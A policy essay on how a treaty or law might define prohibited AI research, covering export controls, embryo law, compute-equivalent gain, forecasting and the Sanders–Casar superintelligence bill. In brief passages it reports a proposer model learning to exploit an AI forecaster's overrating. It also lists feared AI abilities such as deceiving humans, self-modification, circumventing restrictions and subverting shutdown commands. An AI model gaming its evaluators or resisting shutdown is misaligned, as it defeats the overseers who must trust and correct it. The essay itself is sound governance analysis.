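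This definition carefully described how an attack works, but it also described how defenders test for one. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a small working attack to prove it, then sends the details to the software's maker, who may be in another country. When the US government proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, Google objected that it might need tens of thousands of export licences. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal complications. The US government abandoned its proposal and went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate.

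In December 2017 the participating governments kept the technical description but exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. They based the exceptions on activities because attackers and defenders use the same technique. The United States did not publish a revised rule until October 2021, almost eight years after the original entry.

AI research has similar overlaps. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve harder problems or to refuse dangerous requests, and often the developer changes only what is rewarded and uses the same learning algorithm. An annex that lists techniques would probably need exceptions from the start, and each exception would bring back the questions about purpose that the list was supposed to avoid.

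### The definition of an embryo

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 described specific processes, and scientists found another route to the same result. The Act made it a crime to create or keep a human embryo outside the body without a licence, and defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". To prevent cloning, Parliament also banned the technique of replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell.

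In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. They had made her by cell nuclear replacement, which means replacing the nucleus of an unfertilised egg with one from an adult's body cell. Because this involved no fertilisation, a human embryo made the same way seemed to fall outside the definition. The ban on replacing an embryo's nucleus did not cover the process either, because it started with an egg.

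Bruno Quintavalle, of the campaign group the Pro-Life Alliance, argued in the High Court that the Act did not apply, and won in November 2001. Within three weeks Parliament had passed an emergency law against placing such an embryo in a woman. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision, and the House of Lords upheld the reversal in 2003. Lord Bingham reasoned that the Act's purpose was to regulate live human embryos, including these. Parliament could not have meant to distinguish embryos created by fertilisation from others, he said, because in 1990 it did not know that there could be others.

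The judges read the general definition broadly but did not extend the ban on the specific technique. Cell nuclear replacement therefore required a licence, but the Act did not forbid it outright. In 2008 Parliament rewrote the definition so that it no longer depended on fertilisation.

The ruling is somewhat reassuring for drafters of an AI annex, because it shows that a court may extend an outdated definition to something new that is clearly of the same kind. That similarity was easier to judge with embryos, which have the same potential to develop however scientists create them. A court in 2024 would have found it much harder to decide whether o1-preview's training was the same kind of thing as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

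### China's list of AI technologies

The closest existing model for an AI annex is a Chinese proposal on exports. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of technologies that China bans or restricts from export. Of these, 23 concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public had until 15 November to comment. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register before exporting anything on the draft list.

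According to Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the draft would ban the export of large models trained on China's "core data", and of high-performance agents built mainly for sensitive uses such as defence. The restricted entries, which would require a licence, are more detailed:

- The core technology of a large model is restricted if the model reaches any one of three marks: 10^26 FLOP of computation, 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable.
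- Technology for agents is restricted if it reaches stated scores in planning, coordination or tool use. The planning entry, for instance, requires an agent to break a task into at least 20 steps, with 80 per cent accuracy in the breakdown and 90 per cent success on the steps.
- Another entry for agents combines several conditions, including fast reactions and beating 90 per cent of humans on a standard game benchmark. Rong thinks this could affect the technology behind game-playing AI.
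- The entries for computing clusters concern clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator chips. They include methods for keeping a distributed training run going when parts fail, and for scheduling communication between chips.

The cluster entries come closest to naming techniques. Most of the others describe a system's size or performance. The ministry's spokesperson, in CCTV News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), defended the list as clear and limited because most entries have specific technical indicators. These indicators help companies comply and reveal very little about how to build anything.

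But none of the four test cases would have its own entry. The Chinchilla law would help a developer stay below the parameter limit, since it leads to smaller models with the same performance. Rong shows how loosely size follows capability with the example of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks among the world's top ten models even though its 1.6 trillion parameters put it below the limit. The ranking test would catch such a model, and the test never goes out of date. However, a developer cannot know at the start of a project where the finished model will rank, and its rank may change whenever a competitor releases a new model.

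The catalogue's exemptions show how much its purpose differs from that of a halt. The catalogue does not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Rong explains that this exempts DeepSeek-V4-Pro but not Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, a closed model above the parameter limit. Companies that want to release AI technology as open source, or to do joint research using resources abroad, would get automatic licences. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreign customers could also keep using restricted models through programming interfaces.

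These rules suit a government that wants to control who acquires a technology. Chinese laboratories may still invent whatever they like, and there is no point in licensing the export of a method that is already public. Under a halt, however, publication would make matters worse. The commerce ministry also plans to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced, which would not work for a halt because an old training method can still produce a dangerous model with enough chips.

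### Approved methods

An annex could instead list the training methods that developers may use and prohibit all others above a set scale. European law treats food additives this way, allowing manufacturers to use only those on an approved list. For AI, the threshold might be 10^22 FLOP, which would exempt small experiments. A developer planning a larger run would have to show that it would use only approved methods.

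Scher describes a check that would suit such a rule, though without proposing the rule itself. Developers would submit the code for training runs on monitored chips, and inspectors would confirm that every algorithm in it was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. Software could do much of the review so that inspectors would not need to see a company's secrets. The check is meant for cases where a group develops a new method on a small hidden cluster and then wants to use it on a large one. Inspectors would probably know about the largest clusters, so the group would have to reveal its method or do without most of the available computing power.

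Novelty is easier to detect than danger because an inspector can compare the submitted code with a record of past methods. To judge danger, the inspector would have to forecast what a method will do in a larger model, perhaps in combination with other methods. Scher notes that the field has no strong basis for predicting how changes in the inputs to AI development affect a model's capabilities. Scher reasons similarly that, because it is hard to prove that a finished model cannot do restricted research, it is safer to let chips run only approved models than to block only those known to be dangerous.

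Listing approved methods also closes most of the loopholes in a list of prohibited ones. New inventions are prohibited by default, and so are variants of approved methods unless the drafters have allowed for them. The list need not reveal which new ideas work, although companies might have to disclose secret methods to get them approved.

Combinations of approved techniques are still hard to handle. Patent offices have long experience with a similar problem, because examiners must decide whether an invention is new. They check whether a single earlier document already describes the whole invention, which is the more straightforward test. If none does, they ask whether a skilled person would have found the invention obvious from several documents together, which takes more judgement. An annex that approved complete recipes would need only the first kind of comparison. If it approved separate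 components, developers could combine them freely, and the 2016 version might have allowed the transformer because its components were already approved.

Complete recipes would restrain the test cases better, though not equally:

- A large run with a transformer would have been visibly different from anything on a 2016 list. The original experiments would have gone ahead, since the larger of the two main models in the 2017 paper took only about 2 × 10^19 FLOP to train. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with about 3 × 10^23, would have needed approval.
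- FlashAttention would show up as new code. The inspectors would have to decide whether approval of attention included every program that computes it.
- The Chinchilla law would pass unless the recipe fixed the ratio of data to parameters. If it did, the change would be easy to spot. DeepMind trained Gopher on about one token per parameter and Chinchilla on 20.
- Reinforcement learning for reasoning would stand out as a new stage of training. But it starts from a finished model, so inspectors would need to add the computation already spent on that model, or the new stage might fall below the limit.

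A developer could also introduce something new without changing the code, by running an approved recipe on better data or starting it from parameters produced in a secret run. Inspectors would have to check the data and the starting parameters as well.

An approved list burdens people whose work is new but harmless. Above the limit, a new architecture for forecasting weather would need approval, and so would a training method that made a model more honest. Engineers rewrite low-level code whenever they move to a new type of chip, so even an unchanged method might need a fresh review. An approved list also preserves mistakes until someone amends it. If governments had fixed recipes in 2021, they might have written in Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size, and developers would have wasted compute on oversized models until the annex was changed. Supporters of a halt might not mind wasted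 compute, but the same delay would apply to fixing a recipe with a safety flaw.

How much research the rule affects depends on the scale at which it starts. With a limit of 10^22 FLOP, academics could publish new methods from small experiments, and anyone could use them to improve small runs. If the computation required for a given result fell threefold a year, small runs could do what once took 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's limit, after a little more than four years. If it fell tenfold a year, they could do so after two. Progress might be slower if researchers could not test their ideas in large runs. A lower limit would still protect MIRI's threshold better, but it would require reviewing many more projects.

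When a developer applies for approval of a new method, the research controls body still has to decide whether the method is dangerous. It would at least have a working method and small-scale results to examine, and developers could not lawfully use the method on large clusters in the meantime. To decide, the body would need a way to measure how much the method improves training.

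## Definitions by how much a method improves training

If the research controls body could reliably measure how much a method improves training, a treaty might not need to name any techniques. It could prohibit research on any method that cuts the computation needed for a given result by more than a set factor, such as ten. MIRI's report version comes close by restricting methods that need "dramatically" less computation, a word that this rule would replace with a number. A numerical rule would apply to methods that nobody had thought of when the negotiators signed. It would not restrict most research on testing models or explaining how they work, because that research does not reduce the computation needed for training.

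### Compute-equivalent gain

The usual measure is compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the computation needed to match an older method's performance. Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function of scale. For an old training method *A*, a new method *A′* and a fixed measure of performance, the gain is the function *f* for which a model trained by *A′* with compute *C*/*f*(*C*) performs as well as a model trained by *A* with compute *C*. For example, if the old method needs 10^22 FLOP to reach some score and the new one needs 10^21, then *f*(10^22) = 10. A method is scale-dependent if *f* changes as *C* grows.

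Inspectors enforcing a clause against "a gain above 10" would not need to know *f* exactly, only whether it exceeded the limit:

1. Train a model by the old method with an agreed amount of compute, *C*, and record its performance.
2. Train another by the new method with *C*/10.
3. If the second model does better than the first, the gain is above 10 and the method is prohibited.

For this definition to work, the treaty must specify the old method, the measure of performance, the value of *C*, and how much effort inspectors must put into getting the best results from each method.

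Researchers usually measure performance by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Part of the loss is irreducible, since no model can predict text perfectly. On Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curve for transformers, ten times the compute lowers the rest of the loss by only about 19 per cent. A small difference in loss therefore corresponds to a large factor in compute. For example, Gundlach and colleagues found that a small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with the published settings for dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and 5.9 without dropout. On their curve for LSTMs, closing that gap takes roughly eight times as much compute. If they had kept the published settings, the transformer would have looked several times better relative to the LSTM.

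This rule would reverse researchers' usual incentive to make a new method's gain look large. They could make the gain look small by tuning the old method carefully and the new one badly. Inspectors would have to tune both methods themselves, which is expensive. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, tried eight learning rates (which set the size of each adjustment to the parameters) at each of 11 model sizes for every architecture.

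A clause could instead limit how much a method raises performance at a fixed level of compute. This limit is awkward to express as a factor, because benchmark scores stop at 100 per cent and going from 90 to 95 may be harder than going from 50 to 60. A limit on loss avoids this problem but is the compute limit in other units. *f* also has no value if the old method never reaches a given score, however much compute it gets, so the treaty would have to state that any method that does reach that score is over the limit.

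### What the experiments found

In a study first posted in November 2025 and since revised, Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

The study started with ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or replace one component of a system to see how much it contributed. The researchers used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They replaced one component at a time and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

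| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function, the non-linear step inside each layer (SwiGLU for GeLU) | 1.17 |
| Newer way of encoding the position of each token (rotary for sinusoidal) | 1.44 |
| Optimiser (AdamW for stochastic gradient descent) | 1.67 |
| Normalising values before attention and not after it | 1.87 |
| Schedule for changing the learning rate | under 1.05 |

None of these changes reaches 2, and the total across all the components they tested was under 10.

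The scaling experiments compared transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters with LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. The researchers fitted a curve to the best result each family achieved at each level of compute. At a loss of 5.3, the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9-fold. At a lower loss of 4.4 it was 29-fold, and extrapolating the curves to the compute budgets of 2017 gives about 77-fold. On the fitted curves, the gain nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. The gains from components added to the transformer after 2017 did not grow comparably.

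These results could account for a gain of about 3,360-fold at 2023 levels of compute. The move from the LSTM to a transformer with Kaplan and colleagues' proportions contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and everything else 2.6. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

The largest model in the study had 29 million parameters, so the figure of 77 and all the figures for 2023 are extrapolations. When the researchers changed the difference between the transformer's and the LSTM's slopes by 25 per cent in either direction, holding the measured results at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also warn that few people have tried to scale LSTMs, and that better settings might narrow the gap with transformers. They did no experiments on data or mixture-of-experts models, and tested nothing from after 2023.

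Even the measured figures depend on the analysis. Reading the gain directly from individual training runs instead of from the fitted curves changes 7.9 to 5.9. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay published in August 2026, gives the three gains as 6, 28 and 91, apparently from an earlier version of the study. Other researchers cited in the study put the transformer's gain at 20 to 50 at around 10^19 FLOP. It seems safe to believe that the transformer's gain was in the tens by 2017 and grew with scale. That is useful for a forecast, but someone facing prison under a limit of 10 would have good reason to contest the measurement.

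### Scale and baseline

Under that limit, inspectors would permit the transformer if they tested it at the easier loss and prohibit it if they tested it at the stricter one. The figure of 7.9 is also too high for the original transformer, because it includes improvements made after 2017. Without them, it would be about 6.

The effect is clearer for the Chinchilla law because Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for its gain over Kaplan's proportions, assuming that the law is correct. The formula gives a gain of 1.0 at 10^19 FLOP, 1.9 at 10^21, 7.3 at 10^23 and about 18 at 10^24. For mixture-of-experts models, Forethought cites estimates of 7 at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20 at 10^20 in another, well above Gundlach and colleagues' twofold gain. By contrast, Forethought mentions a paper which found that filtering training data helps small runs but does harm with enough compute. A test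 on a small run could therefore lead the treaty to prohibit a method that would be useless to the developers of most concern.

The natural scale for the test is the treaty's training threshold, since the aim is to limit what a lawful run can produce. In MIRI's draft, that threshold is 10^24 FLOP, or a thousand H100s running for a month. Inspectors would need that much compute to train one model by the old method and a tenth as much to train one by the new method, plus whatever the tuning took. They would also have built a strong model with the method they were considering prohibiting.

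Testing at several small scales and extrapolating would take less compute. This would probably have worked for the transformer, whose growing advantage is visible in small models. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip. Extrapolation would have failed for the Chinchilla law. The formula's gain falls from about 1.5 to 1.0 between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, so inspectors would have wrongly expected no gain at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that some methods might make small models worse and large ones better.

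The choice of baseline matters as much as the scale. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with increasing compute. Their gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, even though the method stays the same, while their gain over ordinary transformers stays at 2. A treaty that used an old baseline would eventually prohibit any method that uses a transformer, including methods no better than current practice. The baseline should therefore be close to the best public method when the treaty takes effect.

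Forethought argues that if most important methods help mainly in large training runs, a cap on compute already removes much of their value, and there is less need to ban the research. It expects a ban without a cap to fail because the gains would become too obvious to miss. For example, by 2026 even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM. This is a reasonable argument for putting the cap first, but it is based mostly on pre-training, and Forethought admits that nobody has cleanly measured how the gains from reinforcement learning change with scale.

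### Splitting a large gain into small ones

A limit on each method can allow a large total gain made up of smaller ones, as can the word "dramatically" in MIRI's report version. Suppose the limit is a factor of 2, and a developer finds five methods that each give a gain of 1.6. All five are lawful, but together they give a gain of 1.6^5, or about 10.5. This can happen without anyone planning it, since most of the gains in the table of components are about this size or smaller.

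Gundlach and colleagues found that multiplying separate gains can overstate their combined effect. When they multiplied the gains for all the changes between the LSTM and the modern transformer, they got 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than a Model T did because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. If the combined effect of the five gains of 1.6 shrank by the same proportion on a logarithmic scale, it would be about 4.9.

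This finding is less reassuring than it looks, because it depends on how the gains are measured. Gundlach and colleagues changed components separately in a finished model. A developer seeking approval would more likely add the five methods one at a time and test each against a system that already contained the previous ones. The first method cuts the compute from *C* to *C*/1.6, the second cuts it to *C*/1.6², and after the fifth the developer needs 10.5 times less compute, provided the gains hold at each new scale. The finding does suggest that a developer would have to look harder for the five methods, since some ideas that cut compute by a factor of 1.6 alone will cut it by less when added to the others.

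Negotiators could close this gap by limiting the gain of the whole training recipe over a fixed baseline. This fits the rule's purpose better because, if the training threshold has a tenfold safety margin, a total gain of ten uses it up regardless of the number of steps. But a cumulative limit is hard on individual researchers. With a limit of 10, the first four teams in the example would break no rule, and the fifth would commit an offence with a gain no larger than theirs. If each team published its own method, perhaps in different countries, the total gain might be unknown because nobody had combined all five.

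### Research whose result is unknown

These definitions assume that someone has already tested the method. By the time researchers find that a gain exceeds the limit, they have done the research the rule was meant to prevent, and the whole team knows how the method works. Drafters can address this by tying the rule to the gain researchers expect, or by requiring researchers to stop work and report any large gain as soon as they see it. US policy on dangerous biological research has used both approaches.

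Gain-of-function research changes an organism to give it a new or stronger trait. Some researchers make viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease so that they can learn which natural mutations to watch for. In 2014 the US government paused funding for studies that it anticipated would do this to influenza, SARS or MERS viruses. In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services set up a special review for proposals "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens".

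The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined this wording in January 2023 and found no standard for "reasonably anticipated". One expert said it could mean more likely than not, but others might take it to mean certain. Officials at the health department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accepted that the phrase was open to subjective interpretation. The National Institutes of Health, which funds most of the research, called the criteria well defined, but its own institute for infectious diseases had written extra guidance telling staff to refer a proposal if in doubt. In five years the review group had received three proposals, all from that institute. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that the department had still not adopted standard terms by December 2025.

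An executive order of May 2025 suspended funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. According to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff at the infectious diseases institute listed the projects that might meet the definition, then removed those that in their judgement did not. NIH's principal deputy director called for the full list and paused everything on it. Treatment Action Group, a health advocacy organisation, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research, and reported that NIH had flagged another 172. The dispute was partly about who should decide, so it is only indirect evidence of how consistently reviewers read the definition. But it shows how much the number of affected projects can depend on whether officials include every project that might meet a definition or only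 those they judge to meet it.

The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, replaced policies from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It describes itself as a shift from lists to risk assessment. It prohibits federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible, if serious harm to society could follow. Research that only has the potential for such a result may receive funds after an outside review. A result counts as potential if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. The policy does not define "substantial risk", the phrase that separates prohibited research from research that needs a review. Researchers whose work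 unexpectedly seems to meet the definition must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A week later, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept suspect projects on hold until the agency had written its own rules.

An AI treaty could borrow all three verbs, though they would not work equally well:

- "Seeks" would cover almost any project on training methods unless the treaty attached a number, and few researchers set out to achieve a particular factor.
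- "Achieves" is the most promising, if it comes with a duty to stop and report. A team that saw a gain of 5 in a small test could tell the research controls body instead of running a larger test or publishing. The duty would contain less than it does in biology, where a laboratory can also destroy the virus.
- "Has a substantial risk of achieving" requires someone to forecast the gain.

### How well people and AI models forecast results

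In at least one test, experts did badly at predicting which research ideas would work better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which 25 specialists in language processing compared 45 pairs of ideas. Groups of five spent more than 45 minutes on each prediction and were right 48.9 per cent of the time, about the same as chance. The researchers had chosen difficult pairs, so experts would probably do better on ordinary proposals.

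AI models can now predict the results of machine-learning experiments with some skill. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 288 ideas for improving or worsening small machine-learning systems, on tasks such as predicting taxi fares and identifying dog breeds. Each model received the existing code, its score and the proposed change, and had to predict the new score. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change correctly for 82 per cent of the ideas, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in the results. But all five models underestimated large effects. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2. This is the worst kind of error for a rule with a high limit, because such a rule covers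 only large effects.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used tasks closer to frontier research, including pre-training language models, at a scale that fits on one H100. Models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the results of earlier experiments in the same series. The simplest forecast is that the next score will equal the last one. Models have closed half the gap between the accuracy of that forecast and the best accuracy that random variation between runs allows, and on the current trend they would close 90 per cent of it by October 2030. However, the experiments mostly tested adjustments to known techniques. When Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that AI models submitted in the main tests, it found none with a component new to the literature. The results are therefore weak evidence about how well models could predict the results of experiments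 on something as new as the transformer once was.

The rarity of dangerous proposals adds to the difficulty. Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 would exceed the limit, and that reviewers correctly classify 90 per cent of dangerous proposals and 90 per cent of harmless ones. They would flag about 110 harmless proposals for each dangerous one correctly flagged, and would still miss a tenth of the dangerous ones.

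Applicants could also learn to exploit an automated forecaster. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, gave a language model the records of 100 real training experiments and had it predict the gains from new proposals. They then rewarded a second model for writing good proposals, using these predictions instead of real training runs. Without fresh experimental results, the forecaster eventually ranked proposals worse than random, because the second model had learned to write proposals that the forecaster overrated. Applicants under a treaty would instead want to find proposals that the forecaster underrated.

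When Lin and colleagues regularly added real results, the method worked, and a fairly small open model proposed better changes than OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. But an AI system that forecasts gains well enough for the research controls body to enforce the rule would also let developers skip many experiments, making it a powerful tool for prohibited research.

A more modest use of forecasting looks feasible. In *SciPredict* (2026), which tested predictions of the results of natural science experiments, experts were right only about 20 per cent of the time overall, but they were right on 80 per cent of the questions they considered predictable and 5 per cent of those they did not. If AI researchers are as good as these scientists at judging which results they can predict, a panel could quickly approve the proposals it was sure about and ask for a small monitored experiment on the rest.

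### The four test cases

The table applies a limit of 10 to each advance, using the lowest and highest gains from the sources above.

| Test case | Lowest gain | Highest gain | Result under a limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | About 6, in small models | About 77, at 2017 compute | Depends on the scale of the test |
| FlashAttention | 1 or slightly less, in FLOP | About 3, in chip time | Permitted |
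| Chinchilla scaling law | 1.0, at 10^19 FLOP | About 18, at 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited only in tests above about 2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Unknown in small models | About 10, on two benchmarks | Too close to call |

Lowering the limit to 2 would prohibit the transformer at every scale in the table, and probably reinforcement learning for reasoning. It would still permit every component in the ablation experiments.

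The treaty also has to choose a unit for measuring improvement, such as FLOP or chip time. A rule based on FLOP would permit FlashAttention at any limit. A rule based on chip time that set the limit at a twofold improvement would prohibit it in some setups. The result would depend on the chip, though, so a method could become prohibited when a manufacturer released a new one.

The Chinchilla scaling law is the hardest case to fix by changing the threshold. Its gain was less than 2x at 10^21 FLOP and passed 10x only at a scale that few laboratories could afford when DeepMind published it.

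Whether reinforcement learning for reasoning meets such a definition depends on how performance is measured. The method has little to do with loss on ordinary text, which is the measure in all of Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, and small models may show little of its benefit. Forethought points out that this kind of training needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. An inspector would therefore have to start with a capable model, train it with the method, and test what it could newly do.

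## Definitions by what the resulting AI system can do

Most bans that politicians have proposed define the forbidden AI system by what it can do, not by how it is trained. They may prohibit superintelligence, artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely an AI that can do most of what people can do) or a list of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers. These definitions directly cover the systems people fear. They also still apply when training methods change, because a method invented in 2030 would fall under the ban as soon as it produced a forbidden system. But such a rule restricts research only if someone can trace a finished system's abilities back to the experiments that made them possible.

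### From the system back to the research

Suppose a treaty forbids research toward any system that can carry out a cyberattack without human help. A university team finds a better optimiser while testing on a small network and publishes it. Two years later, a company trains a model with that optimiser, forty other methods, a new dataset and more chips than anyone has used before, and the model turns out to be good at hacking. The optimiser helped, but it would have helped a medical chatbot just as much, so it is hard to say whether the university team did research toward a hacking system.

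Dividing the credit for an ability among several methods doesn't settle which of them is responsible. A model might solve 5 per cent of a set of hacking tasks with neither method A nor method B, 5 per cent with either one alone, and 60 per cent with both. Removing either method from the pair lowers the score by 55 points, so each appears responsible for the entire gain. A court could split the gain equally, but a frontier model combines dozens of methods, and each would then get a share too small to justify blaming anyone. The ability may also depend on computing power. If it appears only in very large training runs, the same optimiser is dangerous only at the handful of companies that can carry them out.

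Like a limit on gains, a test of what the AI system can do comes too late for a ban on research, because a tester can discover an ability only after the training run.

Drafters can try to link research to the resulting system with a connecting phrase. If a treaty bans research "intended" to produce the system, the ban depends on the researcher's purpose. "Would lead to" requires forecasting the research's effects, which experts and AI models do badly when the effects are large. "Could lead to" needs no forecast, but it covers nearly all research that improves general models, since nobody can rule the possibility out. The remaining option is to ban building, owning or using the system and leave the research methods unrestricted.

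### Whether a fuzzy definition would do

Some people doubt that the definition needs to be exact. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, the blogger TsviBT asks what law could stop research aimed at creating things more generally capable than humanity. The suggestions include making it illegal to write an AGI, to conspire to write one, or to pay someone whose job description mentions making one. All of these need a definition of AGI, but TsviBT wonders how much of an obstacle that is. Courts in murder trials already have to decide what the killer intended, which nobody can observe directly, and governments already restrict research on cloning and dangerous viruses. If a company hired nuclear engineers with the stated goal of blowing up a city, a court would presumably reject the defence that they were only doing theory on a whiteboard. TsviBT adds that even a ban people could evade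 would slow the field, because researchers generally want to publish and to think that society approves of their work.

Katalina Hernandez (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, replies that ordinary law can tolerate vague terms because society can survive the errors, as when a court confuses murder with manslaughter. She expects an AGI ban to start out as product-safety law, like the European Union's AI Act, with fines that companies treat as a cost of doing business. Their lawyers would then find ways to keep them just outside the definition, as multinationals do with tax rules, and she thinks a ban that companies had "80% avoided" would be a failure.

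Hernandez mainly criticizes defining AGI by its outcome, as whatever AI companies might develop that could lead to human extinction. If a rule applies only after that outcome, nobody is left to enforce it. She wants to prohibit measurable precursors instead, and to make developers liable regardless of what they intended. Her examples, offered only as illustrations, are systems that can copy themselves without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically.

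Hernandez's objection about timing is correct for a law that applies only after a catastrophe, but few drafts work that way. The definition she criticises contains the word "could", and MIRI's treaty defines superintelligence by an ability to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Both apply in advance, at least on paper, but neither provides a way to find out whether a system qualifies, since no laboratory can safely test whether it could cause a catastrophe. Her argument is better understood as an objection about the difficulty of proof, and it is persuasive on that point.

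TsviBT's comparison with murder is weaker than it looks. A murder court must also infer intent, but it normally starts with a death and works out who caused it and why. A trial over AGI research might start with a paper about optimisers, and the court would have to decide both what the researcher intended and whether the intended thing was AGI. The comparison holds best for people who announce their aim, as OpenAI does in its charter, but companies could evade a law based on job descriptions by rewriting them. TsviBT sees part of this problem, noting that the definition would have to include a general "scientist" AI whose makers could say that it only thinks and never acts.

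The two writers disagree less than this exchange suggests. In the comments below her post, Hernandez tells TsviBT that she agrees with the ideas in the original and that they inspired much of her own. TsviBT is mostly concerned with researchers, who care about their reputations and might give up a field that society had condemned, while Hernandez is thinking of corporate lawyers. A vague prohibition could plausibly deter the researchers and still leave the lawyers plenty of room to find loopholes.

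### The comparison with nuclear thresholds

Hernandez takes nuclear arms control as her model, which she says succeeded by setting exact limits. Her examples are zero yield for nuclear tests, 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and delivery systems that can carry 500 kg over 300 km.

The numbers are real, but most of them were set for purposes other than the one she uses them for. The quantities of plutonium and uranium come from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which treats them as roughly the amounts from which someone might make a bomb and plans its inspections accordingly. Owning more is not an offence, and Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, owns more than 40 tonnes of plutonium. The missile figures come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of export guidelines that about 35 governments follow voluntarily. The treaty against nuclear tests has never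 entered into force, and it prohibits any "nuclear explosion" without defining one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to make nuclear weapons, does not define a nuclear weapon either.

Nuclear law combines broad prohibitions in ordinary words with exact numbers that inspectors use to decide where to look. This supports TsviBT's view on how to word the ban and Hernandez's view that thresholds are needed.

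The comparison with plutonium gives less support to thresholds for abilities, because plutonium is an ingredient that inspectors can weigh. The nearest equivalent in AI is computing power, which Hernandez considers a blunt proxy that companies would learn to get around. Negotiators could not set a limit on "systematic deception" until someone invented a way to measure it.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

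Sanders and Casar's bill combines a broad description of superintelligence with a list of precursors, much as Hernandez recommends. Its penalties include prison for people and what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" for companies, which does not match her expectation about fines.

Sanders and Casar changed their main definition during September 2026. They first wrote "match or exceed", but the text they introduced on 23 September covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) likewise describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability".

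The change from matching people to exceeding them could decide whether a current model is legal, because an AI that equals people would fall under the first wording but not the second. OpenAI released Astra on the day the sponsors announced the bill, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

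To apply the phrase "most domains or tasks", a regulator would also have to decide what counts as one task, since algebra could be one or a hundred. If the regulator used the list of subjects that universities examine, the strongest models of late 2026 might well do better than most adults in most of them. They would do worse on a list that included running a restaurant kitchen or settling a quarrel between neighbours. The regulator would then have to choose which humans to compare the system with, because a system that beats the average adult at chemistry may be much worse than a chemist.

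The list of precursors matters more for current models. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and gives six examples, according to Del Schlangen in Reason (November 2026). It would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed even one of them, and deployment includes use inside a company.

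The AI "superintelligence" ban proposed by Casar and Sanders would cover systems with certain dangerous abilities, such as the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development or to hack into computers by circumventing restrictions. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. A statement from Sanders's office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, adds "subverting shutdown commands."

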